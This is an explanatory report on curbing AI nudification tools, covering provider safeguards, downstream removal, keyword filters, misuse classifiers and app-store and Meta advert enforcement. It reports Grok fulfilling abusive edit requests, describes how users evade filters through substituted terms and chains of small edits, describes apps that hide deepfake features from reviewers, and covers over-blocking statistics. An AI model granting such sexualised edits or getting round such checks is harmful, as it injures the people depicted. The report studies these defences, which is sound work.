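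European law now goes some way towards this. A European Commission memo, which Bot Mutiny quotes from WIRED's report, bars apps that undress people without consent from the EU market "unless they include adequate technical safeguards". These include training the model to refuse, classifying its output and detecting abuse. The maximum penalty is €35 million. The rule depends on an app's safeguards, so it needs no list of bad apps. Presumably, a dedicated site that only asks users to tick a box confirming they have consent would fail, and a general assistant with good enough safeguards would pass. The Commission is also using chokepoints. On the day the ban began, it asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*).

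Even a provider that can see the whole conversation cannot tell whether the person in a picture has consented. Fontana and colleagues had the pictures and the surrounding posts, and still could not establish consent. When three of the researchers labelled the same 200 conversations, they sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person or whether an edit was intimate. A provider can avoid having to judge consent by refusing to sexualise any real person, but then it also refuses adults who want to edit pictures of themselves.

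Relying on providers also requires trust, because a provider that sees everything can withhold that information from outsiders. In late 2025, X refused to give Fontana and colleagues public data they had requested, and it had earlier refused AlgorithmWatch. At the end of the year, the Commission announced a €120 million fine against X, partly for failing to give researchers such access. Without independent audits, which Fontana and colleagues call for, outsiders have to take a company's word that its safeguards work.

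If supporters of provider responsibility are right, assistants with stronger safeguards should be abused less, and abuse of any one assistant should drop after its provider tightens its safeguards. Supporters can promise much less about open-weight models.

### Downstream action

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general argument against relying on models to prevent their own misuse. They argue that a model can follow all its rules and still help someone do harm, because it lacks context. Their main example is a phishing email, which may simply tell an employee that a deadline is near and that he should open a link, just as an honest email would. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so developers could prevent it from writing phishing emails only by blocking all emails. Homework is similar,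 since a model has no way to tell whether a requested essay is an assignment. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this problem as separate from tricks for getting past safeguards, which they think developers may be able to fix.

They conclude that the main defences should be where attackers use the output. Against phishing, they say, the best ones are email scanners and blacklists of web addresses. Their argument therefore supports blocklists that list the places where the harm happens. A list of tools that might have written the email would be useless, since nearly everything those tools write is innocent.

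Intimate images fit the argument less well, and Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about them. They first treated non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as an exception because it is harmful however it is used. After a reader objected, they accepted that a model cannot determine whether a request is consensual, so it can refuse NCII only by refusing all intimate imagery. They considered that trade-off worthwhile because losing nude pictures harms society much less than losing emails. Many developers already refuse all nudes and can try to enforce this in the model, at least if the model is closed.

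So they are close to the supporters of provider responsibility on nudes. The two sides still differ on pictures that are not nude. The most common abusive request in Fontana and colleagues' sample was for more revealing clothing, which a ban on nudity would often miss. A wider ban would catch more of these requests, but would also affect people who sell swimwear or want to see how a dress might look on them.

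In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor had already partly allowed for this. They want models to refuse to create child sexual abuse material. They note that a company running a closed model can review an account's history of perhaps hundreds of requests, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. They would hold anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also concede that open models add substantially to the risk of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and that defending downstream imposes "a great cost on the rest of society".

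In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They treat training models to behave well as one defence among many, and call resilience the most neglected of the others. The paper covers AI risks in general and doesn't discuss non-consensual intimate images (NCII). For NCII, resilience would mean quick removal of the images, penalties for people who make or share them, and schools and police that know how to help victims.

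The federal Take It Down Act has already required public platforms in the United States to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours since May 2026. Whether platforms remove images promptly seems to depend heavily on their incentives. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of X by Qiwei and colleagues (2024), in which all the images reported as non-consensual nudity were still up after three weeks, while X quickly removed images reported for copyright infringement.

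Critics of downstream action say it comes too late. Shultz and colleagues fault existing EU rules for acting only after the harm is done and for relying on victims to find and report the images. The strictest duties also fall on the largest platforms, while most of the harm is on small sites, often offshore. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that only five explicitly target technology companies or developers. The great majority target individuals, which the researchers consider insufficient on its own. Fontana and colleagues cite Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), who found that a new American law did not suppress activity on three forums where people made such images.

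The case for downstream action gets stronger as displacement increases. With 90% coverage but 80% displacement, a block prevents only 180 of 1,000 abusive images and leaves 820. If quick removal and better support halved the harm from each image, they would achieve as much without a block as preventing 500 images. Combined with the block, they would leave harm equivalent to 410 images. But the estimated benefit of downstream action depends entirely on the assumption that it halves the harm. If a picture goes round a school in an afternoon, removing it two days later might reduce the harm by very little.

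### The questions that divide them

Most of these people would accept some of each other's measures. They disagree about which deserve the most effort, and the answer depends largely on five questions of fact.

1. Do words identify harm? If abusive requests contain distinctive words, a cheap filter in a search engine or app store could catch many of them. If they don't, the provider's fuller view becomes more valuable.

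2. Would enforcement hold? Mantzarlis and Chiu need stores, advertisers and hosts to be capable of keeping these services out once they try. If operators return under new names faster than a determined company can remove them, lack of effort was not the main problem.

3. Do blocked users stop? Enforcement is worth much more if most of the harm comes from casual users who give up when a tool disappears, and the case for working downstream is stronger if it comes from committed ones who look for another.

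4. Can providers contain abuse? They would have to refuse most sexualised edits of real people without refusing too much else, and go on doing so as users change their requests. If even a willing provider can't manage this, making it answerable will produce fines and refusals but not much safety.

5. What do open-weight models leave to control? There may still be chokepoints before anyone runs a model at home, at the sites that host models for download, and afterwards, where people share the pictures. How much those are worth depends on how many abusers are willing to run a model themselves, and on how many copies are already on private computers.

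## Can lists of words separate harmful from harmless requests?

A keyword filter makes two kinds of error. It misses harmful pages and requests that contain none of the listed words, and it blocks harmless ones that do contain a listed word. An app store that blocks search terms risks both errors, but those of school filters are better documented because some American school districts have given journalists their logs.

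WIRED's 2023 investigation *Inside America's School Internet Censorship Machine* analysed nearly 13.6 million records of blocked requests from the public schools of Albuquerque, New Mexico. For about three months that year, the district's main filter came from the company Blocksi, and its word list included "assault". The word blocked news articles at least 90 times, including stories from CNN and the Associated Press, and appears to have kept a seventh-grader from reading about Pueblo history on a charity's website. Blocksi's chief executive said the company would not recommend listing the word. More than 57% of what the filter blocked in Albuquerque matched words or domains that a district employee had added.

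Blocklists can also miss harmful material. In January 2024, a parent in Wake County, North Carolina, complained that her son had used his elementary school computer to play a game in which one of the choices was whether to be a porn star. The district replied that the game was on a website it had not restricted at the time, according to GovTech's *Wake County Schools to Implement Internet Filtering Software*. A list of words would similarly miss any harmful page that contained none of them. The district's information security officer also said that the filtering software could both let inappropriate gaming videos through and block a biology documentary.

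Stricter filter settings miss less harmful material but block more harmless material, and the gain can be small compared with the loss. *See No Evil* (2002), a study from the American health-policy foundation KFF, tested filters from six companies. The filters blocked 1.4% of health sites at the least restrictive settings, about 5% at intermediate settings and 24% at the most restrictive, according to PBS (2002). The strictest settings blocked only slightly more pornography. Filters have changed a great deal since 2002, but people who use them at school still complain. The Markup's *Online censorship in schools is more pervasive than expected, new data shows* (2025) describes a national survey in which about 70% of both teachers and students said that web filters get in the way of schoolwork. The figure for teachers was 57% in the 2023 survey.

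### What people asked Grok to do

Requests for AI-made pictures might be easier to list than web pages, because many abusers copy one another. CIR, the British non-profit that examined 1,625 abusive requests to Grok, found dozens of near-identical prompts. More than half of the requests contained similar or repeated language whose only purpose was nudification and degradation. CIR concluded that X could block such phrases quickly without much harm to other users.

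CIR's sample makes the method look more effective than it is, because the analysts searched for keywords to collect the requests and so were less likely to find those with unusual wording. CIR acknowledges this bias. The analysts also collected everything in a single hour on 7 January, when Grok was still granting such requests freely and users had little reason to vary their wording. CIR did not test its phrases on harmless requests. Many of the abusive requests began with "make", "put" or "remove", which are also common in harmless requests to edit a photo. A list of long phrases would avoid most of the over-blocking that these words would cause, but it would miss any abusive request worded differently.

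Users sometimes evade safeguards by substituting terms. Lefkowitz identified such substitutes in a 2026 audit, summarised by Fontana and colleagues, of 43 incidents in which people used Grok to sexualise someone. An audit of 43 incidents cannot show how common this is.

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology collected their own data without searching for any words. In February and March 2026, they used ten accounts to load the public page of Grok's replies at random times each day and save the latest conversations, usually about twenty at a time. They collected 2.04 million conversations containing 5.9 million posts. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of these, and the images were still available for 50,041. The missing images may include some of the worst, since users or X's moderators had probably deleted many of them.

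The model that flagged likely abuse was large and multimodal, meaning it takes in both text and pictures. The human reviewer confirmed 1,526 cases, which a second language model sorted into 11 types of request. One conversation could belong to several types. The table gives the six most common types, each with an invented example of an innocent request that might use similar words.

| Type of request | Share of confirmed cases | An innocent request of the same kind |
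|---|---|---|
| Make clothing more revealing | 60.4% | A shopper shortens the sleeves of a dress in her own photo |
| Change to a sexualised outfit | 54.1% | A dancer previews a stage costume |
| Remove clothing or expose more skin | 42.2% | Someone takes the coat off a figure in a winter picture |
| Swap in a specific costume | 28.4% | A parent tries out fancy dress |
| Add visual effects or props | 25.5% | A film student adds rain to a still |
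| Change the pose or camera angle | 20.2% | A shop turns a model to face the front |

Three-quarters of the cases combined two or more types. A list of only words about undressing could have caught at most 42% of them. A longer list might catch some of the others, since certain costumes have distinctive names, but much of the remaining vocabulary is also used in ordinary fashion and photography.

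Fontana and colleagues found that the harm often depends on earlier edits as well as on the text and the photo. A user may ask Grok to edit a picture it has already altered, and a series of small changes that each look innocuous can turn an ordinary photograph into a sexualised one. A filter that examines each message separately has no record of that progression, however many words are on its list.

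Listing people's names instead of words wouldn't help much either. The targets varied widely, and 86% of cases involved a single target. The two famous people who came up most often appeared in 28 conversations each, less than 2% of the total. The researchers classed nearly a quarter of targets as private individuals, whom no company could list in advance. That share is a rough estimate, because the model that assigned people's public roles was right only 52% of the time when the researchers checked it.

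The Delft data have their own bias, against word lists. X had announced technical restrictions on editing real people into revealing clothing in January, before the study began, and the researchers counted only requests that Grok fulfilled, so the 1,526 exclude any that X's safeguards blocked. If X was already catching the plainest wording, the remaining cases would be unusually hard to catch by wording. Together, the two samples suggest that a phrase list could have stopped a good deal of the abuse in the first week of January and a smaller share of what was still getting through in March. That would have been worth doing, especially as a phrase list costs almost nothing to run, but a lot of the abuse would have continued.

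### Replacing the list with a classifier

Filters that are said to judge meaning can still flag harmless searches. A classifier, a model that sorts material into categories, can judge what a request means and take any picture into account, and school filter companies already argue that this removes the need to rely on lists of words. GoGuardian, which supplied Albuquerque's other filter, says it uses machine learning to assess the content and context of a page, but its software blocked a pupil's one-word search for "gay". It also sent staff an alert about a child who had searched for "how to draw grass", presumably because grass can mean marijuana.

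The model in the Delft study was far more capable, and the published figures show how well it did. The human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of its 2,643 flags, or about 58%. The other 1,117 were false alarms, which made up only 2.3% of the roughly 48,500 harmless conversations in the data.

Both figures are correct. They differ so much because harmful conversations were rare, with roughly 32 harmless ones for every harmful one. Even a small error rate on such a large group produces many false alarms. If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* is recall (the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags) and *f* is the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake, then:

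**share of flags that are right = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *h*)*f*)**

With 98% recall, about what the researchers measured, and a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, the same classifier gives very different results as harm becomes rarer:

| Harmful share of requests | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 3% (roughly the Delft data) | 57% |
| 0.3% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 4% |

A test set that is half harmful and half harmless can therefore make a classifier look much better than it will be in use. It also helps to filter the material first with a quick, reliable check. The 1,526 confirmed cases made up less than 0.1% of the two million conversations. The researchers set aside every conversation in which Grok had made no image, which raised the harmful share to 3% before they ran the model.

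School monitoring shows how low the share of correct flags can be. The company Gaggle, whose software scans pupils' work and messages, alerted the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Fortune (2025) reported that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and that more than 200 were false alarms from homework. Such figures are hard to find because the companies don't disclose their false-alert rates, so outsiders learn them only if a district keeps its own count.

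### Why a classifier with many false alarms is still useful

Fontana and colleagues used the model as a first pass, so their reviewer had to look at only 2,643 of the 50,041 conversations, about 5%, and could discard the 1,117 false alarms. If they had used the model's verdicts to refuse requests outright, they would have blocked those harmless requests along with 1,526 harmful ones. High recall matters most in a first pass, because a reviewer can correct a false alarm but will never see a case the model missed.

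Fontana and colleagues estimated recall at about 98%, which may be too high. They based the estimate on 200 conversations, half of them flagged and half not, whereas about 95% of the conversations in the full data were unflagged. If the model had missed one harmful case in every hundred unflagged conversations, it would have missed about 470. Recall would then be about 76%, and the share of image conversations that were abusive would be 4% instead of 3%. A sample of 100 unflagged conversations is too small to rule this out. The researchers accept that their method probably missed some cases, but they expect the number to be small.

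Only one person reviewed the flags, to spare others from disturbing material. The researchers did not always agree with one another, so some of the 1,117 false alarms may be borderline cases that another reviewer would have confirmed.

A school can combine software and people in a similar way. SWGfL advises that schools in England may find a traditional filter adequate if monitoring software supplements it and staff respond quickly to alerts. A large AI company would struggle to have people review every flagged picture. At the Delft model's flag rate, the 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days around the New Year would have given reviewers about 26,000 pictures to check every day, and probably many more, since abuse was more common then. Companies therefore tend to use another model for the second check.

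### Classifiers in commercial products

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe such a system at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. It screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the chatbot's model already produces as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe examines all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a larger classifier. Only the second stage can block a reply, so the first can raise many false alarms without refusing harmless requests. In an earlier version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

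Anthropic tested the finished system on real traffic without letting it act on what it flagged. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the company's previous system. Cunningham and colleagues also found that context helps, as the Delft results suggest. People paid to attack the system found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt when one classifier assessed each reply together with the request as when separate classifiers assessed them.

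A flag rate of 0.05% is low, but it doesn't measure how many flags were right. Suppose, for illustration, that users seek help with such weapons in one exchange in 100,000. Then at most one flag in 50 could be right, even if the system caught every case. Anthropic might still accept that ratio, because a user loses only one reply to a false flag and very few users would encounter one. The same ratio would be much harder to defend if each flag led to a suspended account or an investigation of a pupil.

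Expecting 0.05% from a classifier for sexualised pictures would also be optimistic. People often edit clothes, poses and backgrounds for innocent reasons, but few have an innocent reason to ask for detailed instructions on nerve agents. Image editing therefore produces many of what machine-learning researchers call "hard negatives", harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which examines a similar two-stage design for Google's chatbot, treats false alarms on hard negatives as a separate error to minimise, alongside false alarms on long samples of random traffic. Measuring them separately makes sense because a classifier can have a low average false-alarm rate across all traffic and still refuse most requests from swimwear retailers.

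Long conversations are also harder to monitor, because every check is another chance for a false alarm. If a monitor has a probability *q* of raising a false alarm at each check and makes *n* independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 0.1%, that is about 10% after 100 checks and 63% after 1,000. Real checks on the same conversation aren't independent, so the true figures should be lower, but the risk still grows with length. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports this problem with a probe that monitors AI agents for hacking. Long harmless sessions gave the probe many chances to raise a false alarm, and language models that judged each session as a whole flagged fewer of these sessions. The probe was still useful, because at a setting meant to allow 5% false alarms, it cut the estimated rate of successful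 attacks that went unflagged from 8.27% to 0.56%.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares safety checks on the text of a request with checks on the resulting image. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden images of all kinds, including violent and sexual ones, and its automated grader classified 685 of the 3,112 resulting images as violations. A classifier that assessed only the text of the request would have caught 77.2% of those 685 images, a model that examined the image would have caught 87.3%, and the two together would have caught 96.1%.

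The text classifier did worse in the product's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it draws. It caught only 47.8% of the violations there, while the image check caught 76.9% and the two together caught 87.5%. OpenAI trained this mode to turn many harmful requests into safe pictures, and it produced far fewer violations. The remaining violations probably came from requests whose wording was less obviously harmful. This classifier was built to judge the meaning of a request, not just match its words, so its misses are good evidence that checking text alone is often not enough.

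The company's next version added a check that analyses the uploaded photo and the request together, which is close to what Fontana and colleagues recommend. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, forbidden images got through on 0.52% of the sexual test prompts, compared with 2.07% for the older version. These percentages match one and four images out of 193 prompts, and OpenAI notes that the difference is not statistically significant. The new version also differed in other ways, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that the joint check was responsible.

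Neither of these system cards gives the share of harmless requests that the checks refuse. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), published a year earlier, does. In tests on artificial conversations, adding the chatbot's own refusals to the checks on prompts and pictures cut unsafe results from 3.1% to 2.5% but raised wrongful refusals from 10.1% to 17.0%. Similarly, KFF found in 2002 that the strictest settings on web filters blocked many more health sites but hardly any more pornography. A better classifier misses less harm at a given rate of over-blocking, but whoever runs it still has to decide where to set the threshold.

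Filters also have a theoretical limit. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that a standard kind of cryptographic puzzle takes as long to solve as cryptographers believe. They concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, so the theorem rules out a universal guarantee for fast external filters but doesn't give an error rate for any classifier now in use.

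## Would app stores and advertising platforms succeed if they enforced their rules?

Supporters of enforcement think Apple's and Google's existing bans on nudification apps would work if the companies applied them properly. The Tech Transparency Project tested the two stores three times in 2026 and found banned apps each time. Whether more effort would have kept those apps out depends on the kind of app.

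### Three tests of the app stores

For its report *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, the Tech Transparency Project searched both stores in January for words such as "nudify" and "undress". It tested dozens of the top results, plus more apps from a list provided by CNBC, using AI-generated photos of fictional women. It asked photo and video generators to undress the woman, and face-swap apps to put her face on a nude body. An app counted if it showed her fully or partly naked, or in a bikini or similarly minimal clothing. Google's store had 55 such apps and Apple's had 47. Since 38 apps were in both stores, there were 64 different apps. The often-quoted total of more than 100 counts the shared apps twice.

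The Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, from April, tested the stores' search functions. Using new accounts, investigators searched for seven terms and tested the first ten results for each, including any adverts. Of the 46 apps that came up in Apple's store, 18 could digitally undress a woman, as could 20 of the 49 in Google's, or about 40% in each. In three of the Apple searches, the top result was an advert, sold by Apple, for one of these apps. Autocomplete suggestions led to nine such apps in Apple's store and two in Google's. These findings weaken the excuse the companies could have given in January, that they had overlooked some apps among a huge number, because their own search software shows the apps to people who type "undress".

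For the October test, the investigators set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old American boy, one with parental controls and one without at each company. Every account searched for the same 14 terms, some explicit and others ordinary, such as "face swap" and "AI photo editor". The investigators tested the first 15 apps from each search and found 135 that they judged to break the rules. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) points out that this total, like January's, included apps that only put someone in a bikini or lingerie.

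| Test | What the investigators searched for | Apps found | Combined downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Words such as "nudify" and "undress", plus a list from CNBC | 55 at Google, 47 at Apple | 705 million |
| April | Seven terms, first ten results | 20 of 49 at Google, 18 of 46 at Apple | 483 million |
| October | 14 terms, first 15 results, from a 13-year-old's accounts | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion |

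The totals in the last column count every download of an app, for any purpose, so the eightfold jump to 5.5 billion doesn't measure growth in abuse. The October search terms included the everyday names of popular photo tools, which would explain much of the rise. One of the January apps, which had more than 10 million downloads, was for trying on clothes.

The count of apps, on the other hand, may be too low. In January and April the investigators used only free features, although they also counted some paid apps whose home screens advertised templates for undressing people. For *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) paid for features when necessary. They found 109 apps that would put a person's face on a nude body, 61 of which required payment to use the feature.

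### Blocking the explicit words

By October, both stores were blocking searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", and Apple blocked one other explicit phrase. The change seems to have come in the spring. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British think tank, reports that in March nudification apps were easy to find in both stores under the terms their makers commonly use. By June, the same searches no longer returned them.

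So the companies could fix the most embarrassing part of the problem within months once they tried, but it is less clear how much they fixed. A search may find no nudification apps because the store removed them or because it only blocked the search term. The October results suggest that much of the improvement came from blocking, because the test accounts still reached 135 apps through terms that weren't blocked.

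App stores can't block general search terms the way they can block "nudify". Blocking "AI photo editor" would hide a whole category of legitimate software, and most people who search for it want to edit a photo. Blocking "nudify" hides almost no legitimate software by comparison, and it may well deter a curious teenager who has heard the word at school. But nobody has measured how many people give up after a blocked search and how many try another term.

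### Photo editors that can also undress people

Many of the apps that come up in everyday searches are ordinary photo editors. One of their functions is inpainting, in which a model fills part of a picture with new content. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that inpainting is now standard in photo editing services, but that people can also use it to remove clothes.

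Daffalla and colleagues examined how many apps of this sort have safeguards. They searched each store for "face swap" and collected 420 apps. They excluded those that had no face-swap feature, didn't run, or accepted only the developer's own background pictures, and tested the remaining 155 by hand. In each app, they tried four times to put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using AI-generated pictures of a light-skinned woman, a dark-skinned woman, a light-skinned man and a dark-skinned man.

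| Result | Apple | Google | Both stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four swaps | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Refused some | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Refused all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |

None of the 155 apps mentioned nudification in its store listing, so neither a reviewer who read only the descriptions nor a filter that searched them for forbidden words would have caught any of the 109. The researchers found no other useful warning signs, and the only way to tell a safe app from an unsafe one was to try it. Popular apps were no safer than obscure ones. Apps whose terms of service prohibited sexual or abusive content were no more likely to have a filter, and privacy policies didn't help either.

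Three academics tested 155 apps by hand, so Apple and Google could surely do the same. In Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*, Zeng said that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions. He and his colleagues recommend that the stores regularly test a sample of apps that generate or alter pictures.

Such a test has to be thorough. Of the 16 apps that refused only some of the swaps, 12 refused the one with the light-skinned woman, so a reviewer who tried only that swap would have passed them. Eight of the 16 failed only on pictures of people with dark skin, so their filters protect some potential victims better than others.

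Google's rules may explain why its apps did better. They require any app that generates content with AI to prevent sexual and other restricted material. At the time of the study, Apple banned objectionable content but had no specific rule for apps that let users create it. The gap between the stores is unlikely to be due to chance, though other differences between them may matter. Even with Google's rule, 59% of the apps in its store failed completely. A rule probably helps, but developers can ignore it if nobody checks.

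### Filters instead of removal

Instead of removing an unsafe photo editor, a store can tell the developer to add a filter, and several developers have shown they can do this quickly. After the January test, a Polish company released an updated Android version of its clothes-fitting app with stronger checks on both the uploaded picture and the result. Three apps that had produced nudity in January blocked such requests when the Tech Transparency Project retested them for its April report, and people could still use them for everything else.

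Over-blocking is a smaller problem here than for an image tool that serves consenting adults. Google's rules already exclude sexual nudity, and Apple's exclude "overtly sexual or pornographic material", so a nudity filter mostly blocks what the stores don't allow anyway. The harmless uses it blocks are largely ones it mistakes for nudity.

The three apps still put the test woman in a bikini, which the Tech Transparency Project considers a breach of Google's ban on apps that degrade or objectify people. Another app refused to produce a topless picture but supplied one in a bikini. Its developer replied that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition". Another company said it had been treating bikini pictures as fashion, but conceded that people could misuse them.

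The disagreement matters because much of the abuse on X involved pictures of this kind. More diligent reviewers can't resolve it, because they would first need to know which edits to forbid. A store could require developers to check the photo, request and result together, as Fontana and colleagues want X to do, but it would then depend on each developer to run that check well.

Developers don't always know what their apps can do. One app in the April test passed its users' pictures to Grok and returned a topless image of the test woman. Its developer said he had "no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content" and tightened the settings. Grok's own app refused to undress women in the same investigation, so a store that tested only that app would have concluded that the model was safe.

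### Apps that change after approval

Hands-on testing works only if the reviewer and the customer get the same app. In November 2026, WIRED described a network of more than 400 apps and websites with hidden deepfake tools. The network included animal portrait generators, fitness programmes and language courses, according to Radar Digital's *More than 400 AI apps and sites were hiding abusive deepfakes* (2026). Outside servers controlled which interface an app showed, so a reviewer who opened a language course might have seen only the language course.

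Adding reviewers would not help app stores catch a harmful app before it goes on sale if the developer shows every reviewer a harmless version. The stores would have to keep testing apps after approval, from ordinary customers' phones, and even then a single test could miss the hidden interface.

Outside investigators still connected the apps with one another, and Gangwar reports that they traced them to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also found that many nudification websites belong to a smaller number of connected operators with shared hosting and branding. Apple and Google presumably know more about their developers than an outsider can find out, so when they catch one app, they could look for others connected to it.

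Apple says it already does some of this. In an August statement quoted by 9to5Mac, it said it removes such apps "as well as the developer accounts behind them". After the November investigation, it removed 19 of the network's apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). The figure of 400 for the network includes websites and apps in Google's store, so it can't be used to work out what share of the network's Apple apps were removed.

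An operator can hide an app's purpose from a reviewer, but has to reveal it to customers. In 2024, Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, found four apps that looked innocent in Apple's store. Their makers advertised them on Facebook and Instagram as a way to remove clothes from photos of women. iGeeksBlog's *Apple pulls an AI “nudify” app after Meta ran ads for it* reports that Apple removed another such app in August 2026, after Meta, which owns both networks, had run adverts for it that featured a deepfake of an American politician. An app store that regularly compared its listings with public adverts would catch some of the apps that get past its reviewers.

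### Adverts from sellers Meta already knew

The best evidence for enforcement is Meta's own record. In a 2026 audit, Indicator found at least 11,336 adverts for nudification websites on Meta's platforms since February of that year. Of these, 5,909 promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta. If those reports came before the adverts, as Indicator's account implies, Meta could have stopped just over half of the adverts by checking each new one against a list it already had.

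Meta eventually removed 85.7% of the adverts and left 1,616 up. But adverts bring in customers while they are running, and these reached millions of people. How quickly an advertising platform removes adverts therefore matters at least as much as how many it removes.

Enforcing the rules would not have been especially laborious. An earlier audit, Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*, found at least 4,431 adverts since 4 December 2025. They led to 13 websites and six apps, an average of about 230 adverts for each. A list of destinations would therefore be far shorter than a list of the adverts' pictures and wording. (Some of the sites were apparently scams that took visitors' money without producing nude images.) Software can also easily find identical adverts, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found over 600 identical ones that Meta had shown to British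 users between April and July 2025.

Meta can compile lists of nudification apps. The Next Web (2026) reports that in early 2025 Meta gave other technology companies more than 3,800 of these apps' web addresses through a shared safety programme. That June it also sued one app's maker, which had run more than 87,000 adverts from at least 135 Facebook pages. Blocking advertisers by name is difficult when a seller can promote the same product from that many pages, so it is better to list the product.

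Meta told Indicator that criminals were changing their tactics to get around its moderation. This may be true of the other 5,427 adverts in the audit, whose sellers or websites Indicator had not previously documented. It doesn't explain why sellers who had kept the same name and address were still getting past moderation.

Katie Paul, who directs the Tech Transparency Project, thinks Meta could stop the adverts before they run but doesn't want to lose the revenue. Her group had investigated a network of accounts that placed nudification adverts through one of Meta's main Chinese advertising partners. Meta removed adverts and disabled accounts during the investigation, but the group reported in July that accounts in the network were still advertising. This is consistent with Paul's explanation but doesn't prove it, because having too few staff working on the problem would produce much the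 same result. Only about 40 of the adverts in Indicator's audit appeared to come from that partner, so dropping it would not have solved the wider problem.

Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) describes worse failures. A September investigation found 332 adverts containing AI-generated child sexual abuse material on Meta's platforms that year. Many promoted nudification apps, and Meta took days to remove the adverts. The material is illegal whatever the advertiser's purpose, so these adverts raise no difficult question about consent or swimwear.

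### Age ratings

A store can also fail by giving an app the wrong age rating. Apple and Google rely on what developers tell them about their apps, and a developer who conceals a sexual feature can get the app rated as suitable for children. In April, 31 of the apps that the Tech Transparency Project identified had ratings that allowed minors to use them. Google responded that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings in its store.

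Parental controls depend on those ratings. In October the accounts with controls turned on were meant to get only apps suitable for a 13-year-old. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026) reports that the Apple account still downloaded 24 of the 135 apps and the Google account 51. A parent who had followed all the companies' recommendations would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

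App stores could fix much of this problem by enforcing their rules diligently. They could give an adult rating to any app that alters uploaded photos until someone has tested its safeguards. This would inconvenience some teenagers who want to use harmless photo filters. It wouldn't stop adults or teenagers using an adult's account, but it would be fairly easy to do.

### Removals and new rules

Apple and Google remove apps when outsiders point them out. After the January test, Google removed 31 apps and Apple said it had removed 28, although the Tech Transparency Project counted 27. After the April test, Apple removed 15 and Google removed seven. In June, Indicator reported that the two companies had removed another 43 apps it had flagged.

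The San Francisco city attorney's July letters gave the companies 28 days to respond. Apple had removed several apps by 18 July, according to *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026). It removed at least two more in August after WIRED asked about them.

All these removals followed a complaint or a journalist's question, which suggests that the companies wait for others to find the apps. The companies may be less passive than they appear, because the public seldom hears about apps that a store rejects or removes on its own initiative. Apple says it works "aggressively" to find apps that break its rules. But investigators with a handful of test phones kept finding them, and some had been in the stores long enough to gain millions of downloads.

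Apple changed its rules in October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the third test. It added a ban on apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rules against hidden or undocumented features. The new wording covers what an app can produce, so an innocent description is no longer much of a defence. It also covers apps that change after review, which Apple calls "bait-and-switch".

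The investigation into the 400 apps and websites appeared only about two weeks later, too soon to show whether the new rules work. Repeating the face-swap audit in 2027 would be a fairer test. If Apple enforces its new rule, the share of unsafe apps in its store should fall well below 80%. A fall to about 59% would only match the share in Google's store, which had the stricter rule all along.

American law gives the companies little reason to act quickly. Daffalla and colleagues explain that Section 230, a federal statute, largely protects the stores from liability for what people do with the apps the stores sell. The Take It Down Act requires services where users share pictures to remove reported images, but that duty probably doesn't cover the stores or most face-swap apps. Suing developers is difficult because only three of the 70 Android apps in the study came from the United States.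 The stores can act more easily because every developer, wherever they live, needs the store's approval.

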